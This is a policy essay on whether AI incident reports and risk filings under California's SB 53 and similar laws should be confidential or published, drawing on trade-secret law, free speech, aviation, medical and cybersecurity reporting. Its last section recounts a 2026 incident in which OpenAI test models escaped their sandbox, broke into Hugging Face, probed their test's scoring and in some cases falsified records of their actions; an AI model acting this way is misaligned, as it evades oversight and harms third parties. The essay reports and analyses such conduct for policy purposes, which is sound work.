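A government that publishes a company's trade secret may have to compensate the company. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property without just compensation, and the Supreme Court applied this rule to trade secrets in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984).

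Monsanto spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental data it submitted to register its pesticides. It sued to stop the EPA from publishing the data or using it to assess other companies' products. The Supreme Court agreed that the data could be Monsanto's property and that publication would destroy its value as a secret. But whether publication was a taking depended mainly on what the law had led Monsanto to expect when it submitted the data.

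From October 1972 to September 1978, the law let companies mark data as trade secrets and barred the EPA from disclosing them. Publishing data submitted in those years could be a taking. The Court found no taking for data submitted earlier, because the government had not yet promised confidentiality, or for data submitted later, because the law by then warned companies that the EPA could publish safety data. Even if publication was a taking, Monsanto could claim compensation but could not stop the EPA from publishing.

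The 1978 pesticide law is a useful model for AI. It allowed the EPA to disclose the methods and results of safety tests even if they were trade secrets. It generally kept manufacturing processes and the identity of inert ingredients confidential, unless disclosure was necessary to protect people or the environment from an unreasonable risk. It also barred the EPA from giving the data to foreign or multinational pesticide companies without the owner's consent. The trial judge had thought that EPA approval gave the public all the assurance it needed, but the Supreme Court left it to Congress to decide whether approval was enough. An AI law could similarly open test results to the public while protecting training methods.

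Under *Monsanto*, California would have more freedom to publish future filings than past ones. A developer could argue that SB 53's public-records exemption promised secrecy for anything it filed while the exemption was in force. That promise would not be absolute, because the Act, as reproduced by CounselStack, lets officials pass incident reports to other government bodies as long as they "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. If the state announced that it would publish filings made from 2028 onwards, developers would have little reason to expect secrecy for those filings.

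But Monsanto received permission to sell pesticides in return for its data, and SB 53 gives developers no licence. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have led the state to publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand. The Supreme Court later said, in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), that selling raisins was not a special government benefit like the one in *Monsanto*. A developer could use both cases to argue that California can't require it to give up trade secrets just as a condition of doing business there. That argument would be much stronger for a training method than for the date of an incident.

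### Free-speech limits on forced publication

The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make companies publish information. Courts are fairly lenient toward laws that compel commercial speech, such as facts about a product a company sells. For many other kinds of compelled speech they apply strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest.

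California lost a case of this kind in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). A state law had required large social media companies to report to the Attorney General twice a year on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled that these reports were not commercial speech and that this part of the law would probably fail strict scrutiny. The court called a company's view of whether posts about election fraud are misinformation "sensitive, constitutionally protected speech" (quoted in Goldman, 2024, *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*). X's appeal did not challenge a separate duty to publish its terms of service.

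A ruling on climate disclosure is closer to AI safety because it distinguishes records of what a company has done from predictions. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that on 9 November 2026, the Ninth Circuit let California require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. The court treated these figures as commercial speech and accepted that they would help investors and reduce emissions.

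The court blocked a duty to report suppliers' and customers' emissions, partly because companies would often have to estimate them. It also blocked a law requiring companies to assess their financial risks from climate change. The court reasoned that companies would have to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and make value judgements on a politically contested subject. It suggested that the state could encourage voluntary disclosure or regulate emissions directly. The decision is preliminary, and the trial court has yet to decide the full case.

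By this reasoning, states could more easily force AI companies to publish incident reports than risk assessments. An incident report, like an emissions figure, describes something that has already happened, while an assessment of catastrophic risk is a prediction. SB 53 instead requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and keeps incident reports confidential.

California could still defend the published summaries because they concern the dangers of the company's own product, and customers might reasonably want to know whether it could help someone make a weapon. The climate law, by contrast, covered risks to companies' own finances. Keeping a report confidential would not necessarily avoid a First Amendment problem, since requiring a company to write an opinion for officials still compels it to speak, though the burden might be easier to justify if the report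 isn't published.

### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has tested both the property and free-speech arguments against AB 2013, the California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In a lawsuit filed in December 2025, it called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

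On 4 March 2026, Jesus Bernal, a federal judge in Los Angeles, refused to suspend the law while the case continued. Law360's *X.AI LLC v. Rob Bonta* (2026) reports that he found xAI hadn't shown that the law would affect any trade secrets. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) explains that he also treated the summaries as likely commercial speech and found that xAI hadn't shown it would probably win on that point.

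xAI appealed, arguing that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect. California replied that the law asks only for high-level descriptions and that xAI had not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November. The law remains in force, and the courts have not yet decided whether it is constitutional.

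OpenAI's summary suggests that a company can comply without revealing much. According to Popular AI, it lists broad sources such as public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. A competitor would not learn from this which documents to collect. But the vaguer the summary, the less it helps a customer judge the model. If the Ninth Circuit allows the law only because the summaries can be this general, states may struggle to require the detail that would make AI disclosures useful.

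### Information hazards

Courts have a test for trade secrets, but there is no comparable test for information hazards. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Information Hazards: A Typology of Potential Harms from Knowledge* (2011). His definition is broad enough to include a company's loss of intellectual property, but people in AI safety usually use the term for a danger to the public.

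Some of the paper's distinctions are useful for deciding what to publish. A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without instructions for carrying it out. An *attention hazard* comes from pointing out that a piece of information is important, even if it is already public.

Attention hazards are the hardest to avoid in a safety report. In a 1999 memo, Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote that the group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Any public warning that a model can help make a weapon could likewise encourage someone to try.

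An information hazard doesn't by itself justify secrecy, and Bostrom's paper doesn't claim that it does. A company also needs to consider how much publication would add to what an attacker already knows, and how much it would help everyone else protect themselves. Several developers have announced that their models may help people make biological weapons, so another general announcement would add little to the danger, but naming an overlooked pathogen could add a lot.

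### Timed release of software flaws

Security researchers often keep the details of a software flaw secret until the software's maker has had time to fix it. Project Zero, a Google team that searches for such flaws, normally gives makers 90 days. If a maker releases a fix within that time, Project Zero waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users can install the fix. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker has seven days to release a fix instead of 90.

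The deadlines put pressure on companies that might otherwise leave a flaw unfixed indefinitely. In 2025, Project Zero also began to announce the affected maker and product, and the date the deadline expires, within about a week of reporting a flaw. The public learns that a problem exists but not how to exploit it. AI incident reports could work the same way, with an immediate notice followed by a fuller account.

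Biological information is harder to release safely because nobody can patch the human immune system the way they can patch software. Some other defences can be updated, such as the software that gene-synthesis companies use to check orders. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), by researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere, found that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that this screening software often missed the genes for them. The researchers worked privately with the software's makers on a fix before publishing. The improved software still missed about 3% of the sequences most likely to work, and the researchers restricted the most sensitive data to approved readers.

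For a danger like this, publication should depend on whether a fix exists, not on a set date. But a company could keep saying that the fix wasn't ready, so someone outside the company would need to review the delay regularly.

### Dividing a report on biological capabilities

Suppose a company has tested a new model before release and written a ten-line report on its biological capabilities. The table below suggests who should be able to read each line, and when. The model and the figures are invented.

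| Line in the report | Who should see it, and when | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model has crossed the company's threshold for helping novices make known biological weapons. | Everyone, by release | It warns the public without explaining how to make anything. |
| Nine of 20 novices using the model completed a harmless laboratory task, compared with four of 20 without it. | Everyone, by release | Readers need it to judge whether the threshold decision was right. |
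| In testing, the safeguards blocked 97% of dangerous requests. | Everyone, by release | Customers and researchers can compare it with other models. |
| Rewording a request in a certain way gets past the safeguards. | Everyone, after the company fixes the problem | Until then, attackers could copy the wording. |
| The model can disguise a DNA order so that screening software misses it. | Screening companies now; everyone after they fix the problem | The companies need to act first. |
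| The disguised order was for a particular pathogen. | Cleared readers | The name could draw attackers' attention to it. |
| The model helped most with one step of the laboratory work. | Cleared readers | It shows attackers where to ask for help. |
| Full transcripts of the tests are attached. | Cleared readers | They could serve as instructions. |
| The company removed 1,400 listed papers from the training data. | The number to everyone by release; the list to cleared readers | The list would help an attacker find the most useful papers. |
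| A new training method improved the model's scientific reasoning. | A regulator, if it needs the information | It is a trade secret that the public doesn't need in order to judge the danger. |

Only the last line would be withheld mainly to protect a trade secret. The dangerous lines would need to be withheld even if the company had no competitors. The public could still see the company's conclusion and some of the evidence for it.

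People would probably dispute the second line. With only 20 people in each group, a difference of nine to four could easily be due to chance, and a statistician could point this out without seeing the transcripts. Someone might also object that the harmless task was much easier than making a weapon. A government that kept the whole report secret would not hear these criticisms.

Publishing the third line carries some risk, because attackers would learn that about three in every hundred dangerous requests get through. But once the company has released the model, they can discover that by trying. The fifth line is harder to judge, because even a notice that screening has an unspecified weakness could tempt someone to look for it. The company might reasonably say nothing publicly until the screening companies have had a few weeks to respond.

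Cleared readers should also check what the lines reveal in combination. The name of the pathogen and the laboratory step might each be fairly harmless alone, but together they could show an attacker what to work on. The company shouldn't make this judgement alone, because it could keep an embarrassing result out of the news by calling it dangerous.

### What the confidential filings contain

Neither trade secrets nor information hazards would justify withholding most of a California incident report. The incident's date, the reason it qualifies for reporting and whether it involved internal use of a model would rarely help a competitor or an attacker. The short description might mention an unreleased product or a flaw the company hadn't fixed, but officials could remove that sentence and publish it later.

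The case for keeping summaries of internal-use assessments secret is stronger. They may reveal what an unreleased model can do, which is valuable to rivals and sometimes to attackers. But much of that value is temporary. A general statement that a company considers its internal models riskier than last quarter would also usually reveal little. The state laws protect the whole summary indefinitely, even if the company later publishes the same facts in a system card.

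The European Union's case for confidentiality is stronger because its regulator receives more information. A full Model Report or a root-cause analysis of an incident is likely to contain trade secrets and details of weaknesses in a company's defences. Officials could still publish a version that leaves both out, as Illinois already expects companies to do with their audit reports.

Publishing a whistleblower's report could identify the employee who wrote it, so these reports need protection even when they contain nothing dangerous or commercially valuable.

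California's records law could protect sensitive passages before SB 53. It recognises trade secrets, lets an agency withhold information when the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighs the public interest in disclosure, and generally requires the agency to release whatever it can reasonably separate from the withheld material. SB 53's redaction rule for companies' published documents follows a similar approach. The blanket exemption for filings therefore matters most for passages that the state would otherwise have had to release.

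A practical defence of the exemption is that the two people California has funded for this work could easily misjudge a technical passage, and its release could not be undone. But delaying release so that the company can object and a biologist or security expert can check the text would remove much of that risk. The risk would not justify keeping the date of a three-year-old incident secret.

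## Whether confidentiality brings fuller and franker reports

Supporters of confidential reporting say that companies will tell an agency more if the public can't read their reports. If so, even a blanket exemption from public-records law might be worthwhile, because companies would file reports that they otherwise wouldn't. Frontier developers have had to report incidents to California only since January 2026, and the state hasn't published its first annual summary, so most of the available evidence comes from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity.

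### A model of the decision to report

Reporting an incident can cost a company staff time, customers, legal fees and unwelcome attention from regulators. As *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) points out, the company bears these costs alone, while everyone who learns from the incident benefits. A company that cares only about money will therefore report only if

*C* < *p* × *F*

where *C* is the cost of reporting, *p* is the chance that someone detects its silence, and *F* is the penalty for staying silent.

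SB 53 caps the fine, *F*, at $1 million. Even if detection were certain, the fine alone could not make it worthwhile for a company to file a report that would cost it more than that.

Confidentiality lowers *C*, because customers and competitors don't see the report. But it may also lower *p*. If companies publish their reports, an employee, customer or rival who knows about an incident can see that the company hasn't reported it. If the reports are confidential, only the agency can see what has been reported, and it may not know about the incident. The table gives an example with invented figures.

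| Incident | Type of report | Cost of reporting | Chance of detection | Expected fine | Does the company report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embarrassing | Published | $5 million | 30% | $300,000 | No |
| Embarrassing | Confidential, same chance of detection | $100,000 | 30% | $300,000 | Yes |
| Embarrassing | Confidential, lower chance of detection | $100,000 | 5% | $50,000 | No |
| Minor | Published | $200,000 | 30% | $300,000 | Yes |
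| Minor | Confidential, lower chance of detection | $100,000 | 5% | $50,000 | No |

Confidentiality gets a company to report an embarrassing incident only if outsiders remain fairly likely to find out about it. It also means that the company does not report a minor incident it would have disclosed publicly.

The fine would have to exceed about $16.7 million ($5 million divided by the 30% chance of detection) to make the company publish the embarrassing incident. A fine above $2 million would get a confidential report, even with a 5% chance of detection. The $10 million maximum in an earlier version of SB 53 would therefore have produced a confidential report but not a published one. In general, confidentiality reduces the fine needed if it cuts the cost of reporting by a larger proportion than it cuts the chance of detection.

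A company caught concealing the embarrassing incident could face a scandal as well as the fine. If the scandal would cost it another $50 million, a 30% chance of exposure would be enough to make the company publish. The victim of an incident may also announce it first, as Hugging Face did in July 2026.

The model covers whether a company reports an incident, but not how much detail the company gives. SB 53 requires only a short description of the incident, so a company can usually leave out an embarrassing cause without risking a fine. Confidentiality makes it less damaging to include the cause but doesn't give the company a reason to do so.

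A duty to report can also discourage companies from looking for problems. Kolt and colleagues warn that some developers may test their models less rigorously if they have to disclose the results. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that if a law requires companies to report their risk assessments but sets no minimum standard for them, a company can avoid reporting by skipping the assessment. Confidentiality reduces the incentive to avoid looking for problems but does not remove it.

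### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

The best-known confidential reporting scheme is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which collects accounts of mistakes and near misses from pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) is among the papers that suggest copying its confidentiality so that AI companies are less hesitant to report.

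The system grew out of the crash of TWA Flight 514, which hit a mountain in Virginia on 1 December 1974 after its crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly survived. According to NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*, United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for telling other airlines.

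The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975 and promised not to punish people for most of the errors they reported. Few took part because, according to Eisenbraun (1980) in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, pilots and others believed the FAA had manipulated or left out data they had given it for a study of near-collisions. The FAA had also run a near-miss reporting scheme from 1968 to 1971. It withdrew its offer of immunity after about a year, and reports fell so sharply that it abandoned the scheme.

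The FAA therefore asked NASA, which had no power to punish pilots, to run the new scheme. NASA took over on 15 April 1976. Its analysts could telephone a reporter for details, but then sent back the strip of the form with the reporter's name on it, deleted anything else that might identify the reporter, and destroyed the original after 45 days. Before aviation groups agreed to recommend the scheme to their members, the FAA also agreed to remove airlines' names from the database.

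Reynard was the system's director when he wrote *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, which distinguishes two kinds of immunity. *Use immunity* prevents the FAA from using a report to punish anyone. *Transactional immunity* protects the reporter from a penalty even if the FAA learns of the violation another way. To qualify for transactional immunity, the reporter must have broken the rule by accident, had no other violation in the previous five years, and sent the report within ten days. Reynard thought a reporting system could succeed without transactional immunity but not without use immunity.

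Originally, one report gave transactional immunity to everyone involved in the incident. Langhorne Bond, the head of the FAA, complained in 1979 that the immunity had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in two years, while 324 had gone ahead. He also said that an airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have broken a rule. Bond wanted to abolish the immunity, but after Congress and the industry objected, he agreed to keep it for the person who filed the report.

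### What the aviation record shows

Eisenbraun says reports rose about tenfold when NASA took over. Billings, one of the system's founders, counted 1,464 in the first three months, though its designers had expected about 2,000 a year. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) puts the total at more than 2.3 million, with over 10,000 arriving in a typical month. Many are frank. Reynard found that people admitted to human error in more than 70% of reports.

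The tenfold rise suggests that it matters who receives the reports, because the FAA had already offered immunity in 1975. But at the same time, aviation groups began to encourage their members to take part, and the new scheme removed airlines' names. Without a comparison group, nobody can say how much of the rise each change caused.

The system also kept growing after 1979, which suggests that it didn't need the broader immunity. Some of that growth may be duplicate reports, however. Eisenbraun predicted that several people might report the same incident, since each now had to file a report to be protected.

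A large number of reports doesn't guarantee that they are useful or complete. NASA acknowledges that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of what goes wrong, and it doesn't verify them. Bond said that his regional directors had learned nothing significant from the system. But some reports led to changes. One pilot reported that controllers near Las Vegas had cleared him to descend to 3,500 feet in an area where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. It was the second such report, and the FAA changed its procedures after NASA told it about the problem.

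The ASRS keeps reporters' identities secret but publishes much of what they say. Anyone can search NASA's *ASRS Database Online*, which includes reporters' accounts with the identifying details removed. In California, by contrast, Cal OES knows which company filed each AI incident report but does not publish the company's account of what happened.

The law California enacted also offers companies neither kind of immunity. Cal OES may share an incident report with other state agencies, possibly including the Attorney General, who can sue the company. A developer is therefore protected from publicity but can still be punished, whereas the promise not to punish pilots was a central part of their arrangement.

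The two systems also cover different events. The ASRS excludes accidents, and if someone reports one, NASA sends the report, with the person's name, to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents and publishes its findings. Three of the four kinds of incident that companies must report under SB 53 involve actual harm, so most of them would count as accidents in aviation. The ASRS is therefore a better argument for confidential reports of AI near misses, most of which California doesn't collect, than for keeping the most serious incidents secret.

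### Medical errors

Hospitals have used both confidential and public reporting. In *To Err Is Human* (2000), the US Institute of Medicine recommended that hospitals be required to report errors that caused death or serious harm, and that the public be able to learn about those errors. Reports of less serious errors and near misses would be voluntary and confidential.

*Error Reporting and Disclosure Systems* (Weissman et al., 2005) surveyed leaders of 203 hospitals in six states with different reporting rules. Sixty-nine percent thought that a mandatory system without confidentiality would discourage staff from reporting incidents within the hospital, and 79% thought it would encourage lawsuits. Most wanted the state to keep hospitals' names confidential, but 22% of leaders in states that already had public disclosure were willing to release the names, compared with 4% to 6% elsewhere. Experience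 may have made disclosure seem less threatening, or hospitals in those states may have been more open to begin with. The survey measured executives' expectations rather than staff behavior.

Two states' systems show how hard it is to measure directly how confidentiality affects reporting. Pennsylvania keeps hospitals' reports confidential and receives more than 200,000 a year. Minnesota publishes the number of events at each hospital and receives a few hundred. The difference comes mainly from the rules on what to report, rather than from confidentiality. Pennsylvania requires reports of events that harmed nobody, while Minnesota requires only those on a short list of serious events, such as surgery on the wrong part of the body.

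Confidential systems also miss many incidents. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), a report by the inspector general of the US health department, compared harmful events found in Medicare patients' records with the hospitals' internal incident reports. The hospitals' systems had captured only about 14% of the events. In most of the missed cases, staff hadn't realised they should report the event. A clearer definition of what to report might have helped more than stronger confidentiality.

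Publication can make reports less accurate. New York publishes death rates for heart surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were. Green and Wintfeld (1995), in *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons*, found that hospitals began recording many more illnesses that raised a patient's risk. This made their adjusted death rates look better, even if the patients were no sicker than before. An AI developer that had to publish its incidents could similarly make them sound less serious.

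### Cybersecurity breaches

Research on cyberattacks offers more direct evidence that companies hide bad news. *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compared attacks that companies disclosed with attacks that they withheld and outsiders later discovered. Share values fell by about 3.6% in the month when outsiders discovered a withheld attack, compared with 0.7% for attacks that companies disclosed. The paper estimated that managers disclosed an attack only when investors already thought there was a 40% chance that it had happened.

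This fits the model, in which companies hide the incidents that would be most damaging to report and disclose more as detection becomes more likely. But the difference in share prices may overstate how much worse the hidden attacks were, because investors may also have been reacting to the concealment.

Companies can withhold information from a regulator even when their reports would be confidential. In late 2016, while the Federal Trade Commission was conducting a non-public investigation of Uber's data security, hackers stole information about 57 million of the company's users and drivers. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 and did not tell the commission about the theft for a year. In 2022, a jury convicted Joseph Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing the investigation.

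Legal protection isn't always enough either. Since 2015, US law has shielded companies from lawsuits for sharing signs of cyberattacks with the federal government and exempted the information from public-records requests. Yet participation in the government's automated sharing programme fell by more than half between 2020 and 2022, according to a 2024 report by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general.

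Congress offered stronger protection in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. The Act requires companies to report major incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It generally prevents governments from taking enforcement action based solely on information in a report and keeps the report itself out of court. CISA had not finished the detailed rules three years later, so there has been little chance to see whether companies report more frankly as a result.

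### Why AI companies differ from pilots

A pilot who reports to the ASRS can remain anonymous among thousands of others. In February 2026 alone, the system received 8,846 reports, including 4,695 from airline and air taxi pilots. If California's large developers reported five incidents in a year, each of SB 53's four categories would average just over one report.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents involving AI agents, recommends that standardised reports avoid narrative text and use categories broad enough to contain several reports each. For California, that might mean publishing only the total number of incidents, or combining several years of data. Either would protect the companies but remove most of what an engineer elsewhere could learn. The ASRS has so many reports that it can publish the narratives.

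Removing a company's name from a report may also not hide its identity. Kolt and colleagues point out that readers could sometimes identify a developer from the tests described. Arnold and Llerena suggest that laws could let companies anonymise and combine their reports before sending them to government. That would reassure companies, but officials could not then ask the company involved what had happened or check whether it had fixed the problem.

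Another difference is that pilots report their own mistakes, while companies report as organisations. A pilot can write an honest account in an evening and has a personal interest in preventing crashes. A company's account is likely to go through engineers, managers and lawyers, any of whom may remove something. The company also has to consider its investors, customers and rivals.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote for the state's governor, suggests that reporting may work better for risks that the reporting parties share an interest in revealing, or when they have a safe harbour or other incentive to report. AI developers probably share an interest in learning about a new way to steal model weights, but they have less interest in revealing that one of them ignored its own safety rules.

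Letting individual employees report would be closer to the aviation system. SB 53 protects certain employees who report to the Attorney General, but only if they have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public, or that the company has broken the law. An engineer who misconfigured a test environment and noticed in time would usually not qualify. Even under a broader rule, the engineer might fear the employer more than the state. Only a few people may have worked on the test, so managers could easily guess who had reported the mistake.

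### Recent proposals for AI incident reporting

In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found no widely adopted system for collecting AI near misses and no agreement on what incident reports are for. A few lines may be enough to alert officials to something that needs investigating, but a report that has to explain the cause must include much more.

ARI's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) proposes a voluntary, confidential system whose form requires as little information as possible but lets reporters add as much as they like. Such a form takes little effort to complete, but Sidhu and colleagues warn that open-ended questions with too little guidance may produce uninformative reports unless a formal investigation follows. The European Commission treats reporting as a staged process, in which companies first give a likely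 cause and then the definitive one in a later report.

Governments could also reward companies for reporting. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests legal protection or "good faith" credit with regulators for companies that disclose near misses. In the earlier example of a confidential report with a 5% chance of detection, a benefit worth a little over $50,000 would be enough to make the company report. At present, companies may instead have an incentive to withhold information. Arnold and Llerena note that companies that volunteer information face more scrutiny than those that say less.

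Other proposals would make unreported incidents easier to detect. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* recommends that governments support independent incident databases, which could be used to check companies' reports. Members of the public may see problems that a company misses. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitoring, reported 38.3% of incidents. But a database built from users' complaints will rarely include incidents that occur inside a company's own test environment.

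*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would reduce companies' freedom to decide what counts as an incident. Before releasing a model, a company would write a "national security case" stating its claims about the model's safety. Any event that weakened one of those claims would be an incident that the company had to report to a government agency. An inspector could then compare the event with a written claim, which should be easier than deciding whether the event "materially" increased catastrophic risk. But a company could avoid reports by making fewer or vaguer claims.

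New York's RAISE Act will soon provide a test of some of these ideas. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that the Act gives some organisations a reason to avoid reporting. They recommend making reports less burdensome to file and setting standards for how companies document incidents and handle conflicts of interest.

Governments can require reports and still protect the people who make them. *Beyond Predictable Paths* cites a 2014 European Union aviation regulation that combines mandatory and voluntary reporting, removes identifying details, and protects people from punishment for honest mistakes. California could adopt part of this approach through a narrow safe harbour that would bar the Attorney General from using a company's report as evidence against it. A company would then have less to fear from explaining an incident fully, even if the state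 later published the explanation.

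## What the 2026 OpenAI–Hugging Face breach showed about both channels

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. They obtained some of its internal data and credentials, but nobody suffered physical harm. California officials said SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the breach, so almost everything the public knows about it came from Hugging Face, OpenAI's voluntary statements, and outside reviewers, journalists and state lawyers.

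### From the first notice to the full reports

Hugging Face told the public first, in its *Security incident disclosure* of 16 July 2026. The notice described an attack by an autonomous AI system, advised users to replace their access tokens, and said the company had informed law enforcement. Hugging Face did not yet know whose model had attacked it, so it could not have contacted OpenAI privately, but a public notice could still reach OpenAI.

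OpenAI connected the models' activity to the breach on 20 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert the day before had led staff to that activity. The company doesn't say whether Hugging Face's notice helped. On 21 July, it informed Hugging Face and published a statement.

In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that its own security team had discovered the activity, but not how long that had taken. On 24 July, Reuters reported that, according to its sources, OpenAI had failed to notice for a week. The attorneys general of 15 states wrote to OpenAI in early August to demand answers. Like the public, they were relying on press reports, and their letter, published by the office of the Iowa Attorney General (2026), cited the Reuters article as evidence. OpenAI's later timeline supports the Reuters report, since it puts the alert eight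 days after the models first got into Hugging Face's servers.

Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that, within days, AI executives were publicly demanding more detail and OpenAI had promised a technical report "for everyone". Four days later, Hugging Face published a 23-page account, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its statement (Forlini, 2026). The bullet points did contain facts that Hugging Face could not have known, namely that the more capable of the models was an internal prototype OpenAI never meant to release, and that the models had also used four accounts on four other companies' services.

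OpenAI disclosed more at a security conference on 5 August and published its full report on 26 August. An outside review by METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI safety, came out the same day. According to Fortune, OpenAI's report is 37 pages long and the review is 91.

Some officials heard from OpenAI privately. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other government authorities. California Attorney General Rob Bonta later said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). These contacts were a kind of confidential reporting, although SB 53 did not require them. Neither side has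 published what OpenAI said.

### What the outside reviewers could examine

Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment, read or analysed about 1,300 records of the models' activity, and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They and the company agreed on seven questions to investigate. Six were about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether the design of the test had contributed.

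The review corrected the public account in two ways. It found that about 700 agents, or separately running copies of the models, took part in the attack, rather than the one or two previously believed, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). It also concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how their test's scoring worked, whereas OpenAI had said in July that they broke in to get the answers. A report to Cal OES within SB 53's 15-day limit could easily have contained both mistakes, and nobody outside government would have been able to correct them.

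The reviewers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security failure had spread, or whether the company's investigation and planned fixes were adequate. They also did not consider whether the breach was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI limited the review to events between 26 June and 13 July, although one of its teams had seen warning signs in late May and the models were still active in the company's own network on 19 July.

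OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the review except a general description of the review's scope and terms. The reviewers said they had noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. They noted, for example, that OpenAI had withheld information about how it trained and used the main model, to protect its intellectual property. The reviewers couldn't run that model themselves and depended on OpenAI to supply the records.

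In July, Arnold and Llerena listed questions about the breach that officials would want answered. By 26 August, the public had answers to many of them, but outsiders had examined only the answers about the models' behaviour.

| Question | Public answer by 26 August | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| What had OpenAI told the models to do? | Complete hacking exercises using one specified method | Outside reviewers |
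| Did the models hide their actions? | Some falsified records of what they had done, in small trials | Outside reviewers |
| Had OpenAI seen earlier signs? | Yes, one team had in late May | OpenAI |
| How long did OpenAI take to notice the breach? | Eight days | OpenAI |
| When did it tell Hugging Face? | The day after it made the connection | OpenAI |
| Could OpenAI have caught it sooner? | Yes, its existing monitoring system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach, but it was not running on these tests | OpenAI |

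Some of OpenAI's answers are embarrassing, which makes them more credible. The company admitted that the managers who handled a related security problem on 5 July had not heard about the May warning signs. But outsiders can't tell whether it left out anything worse. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that the review was good but barely covered OpenAI's organisational failures. METR itself wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with much broader access, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

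### Incidents that no victim announced

The breach became public quickly because Hugging Face had the expertise to detect it and chose to announce it. An earlier incident, in which agents hijacked a German website in May, took much longer to come out. OpenAI had not disclosed it, and Reuters linked the company to the agents only after OpenAI had published its August report, as Mission Local recounts.

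Comparing the two cases suggests that voluntary disclosure depends partly on whether someone else is likely to reveal the incident first, but the comparison is imperfect. The May incident may have been much less serious, or OpenAI may have found out about it late. On 28 July, the company said it had found nothing else as severe or extensive as the attack on Hugging Face, which could be true even if it already knew about the German website.

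OpenAI's public statement may also have prompted Anthropic and Meta to disclose incidents, either by leading them to check their records or by making it less embarrassing to publish what they already knew. In late July, KQED observed that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that models had escaped their controls, and warned that silence from companies such as Meta and Google DeepMind did not mean they had nothing to disclose. Anthropic reported its three incidents on 30 July, and Meta disclosed at least one at around the same time. A confidential report to Cal OES would not have had this effect unless the office had asked other developers to look for similar incidents.

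### Whether SB 53 covered the breach

California legislators questioned the companies and the state at a joint hearing on 10 August. The agenda, in the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Cal OES and the security company Palo Alto Networks as witnesses. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of Cal OES, said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office later said the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

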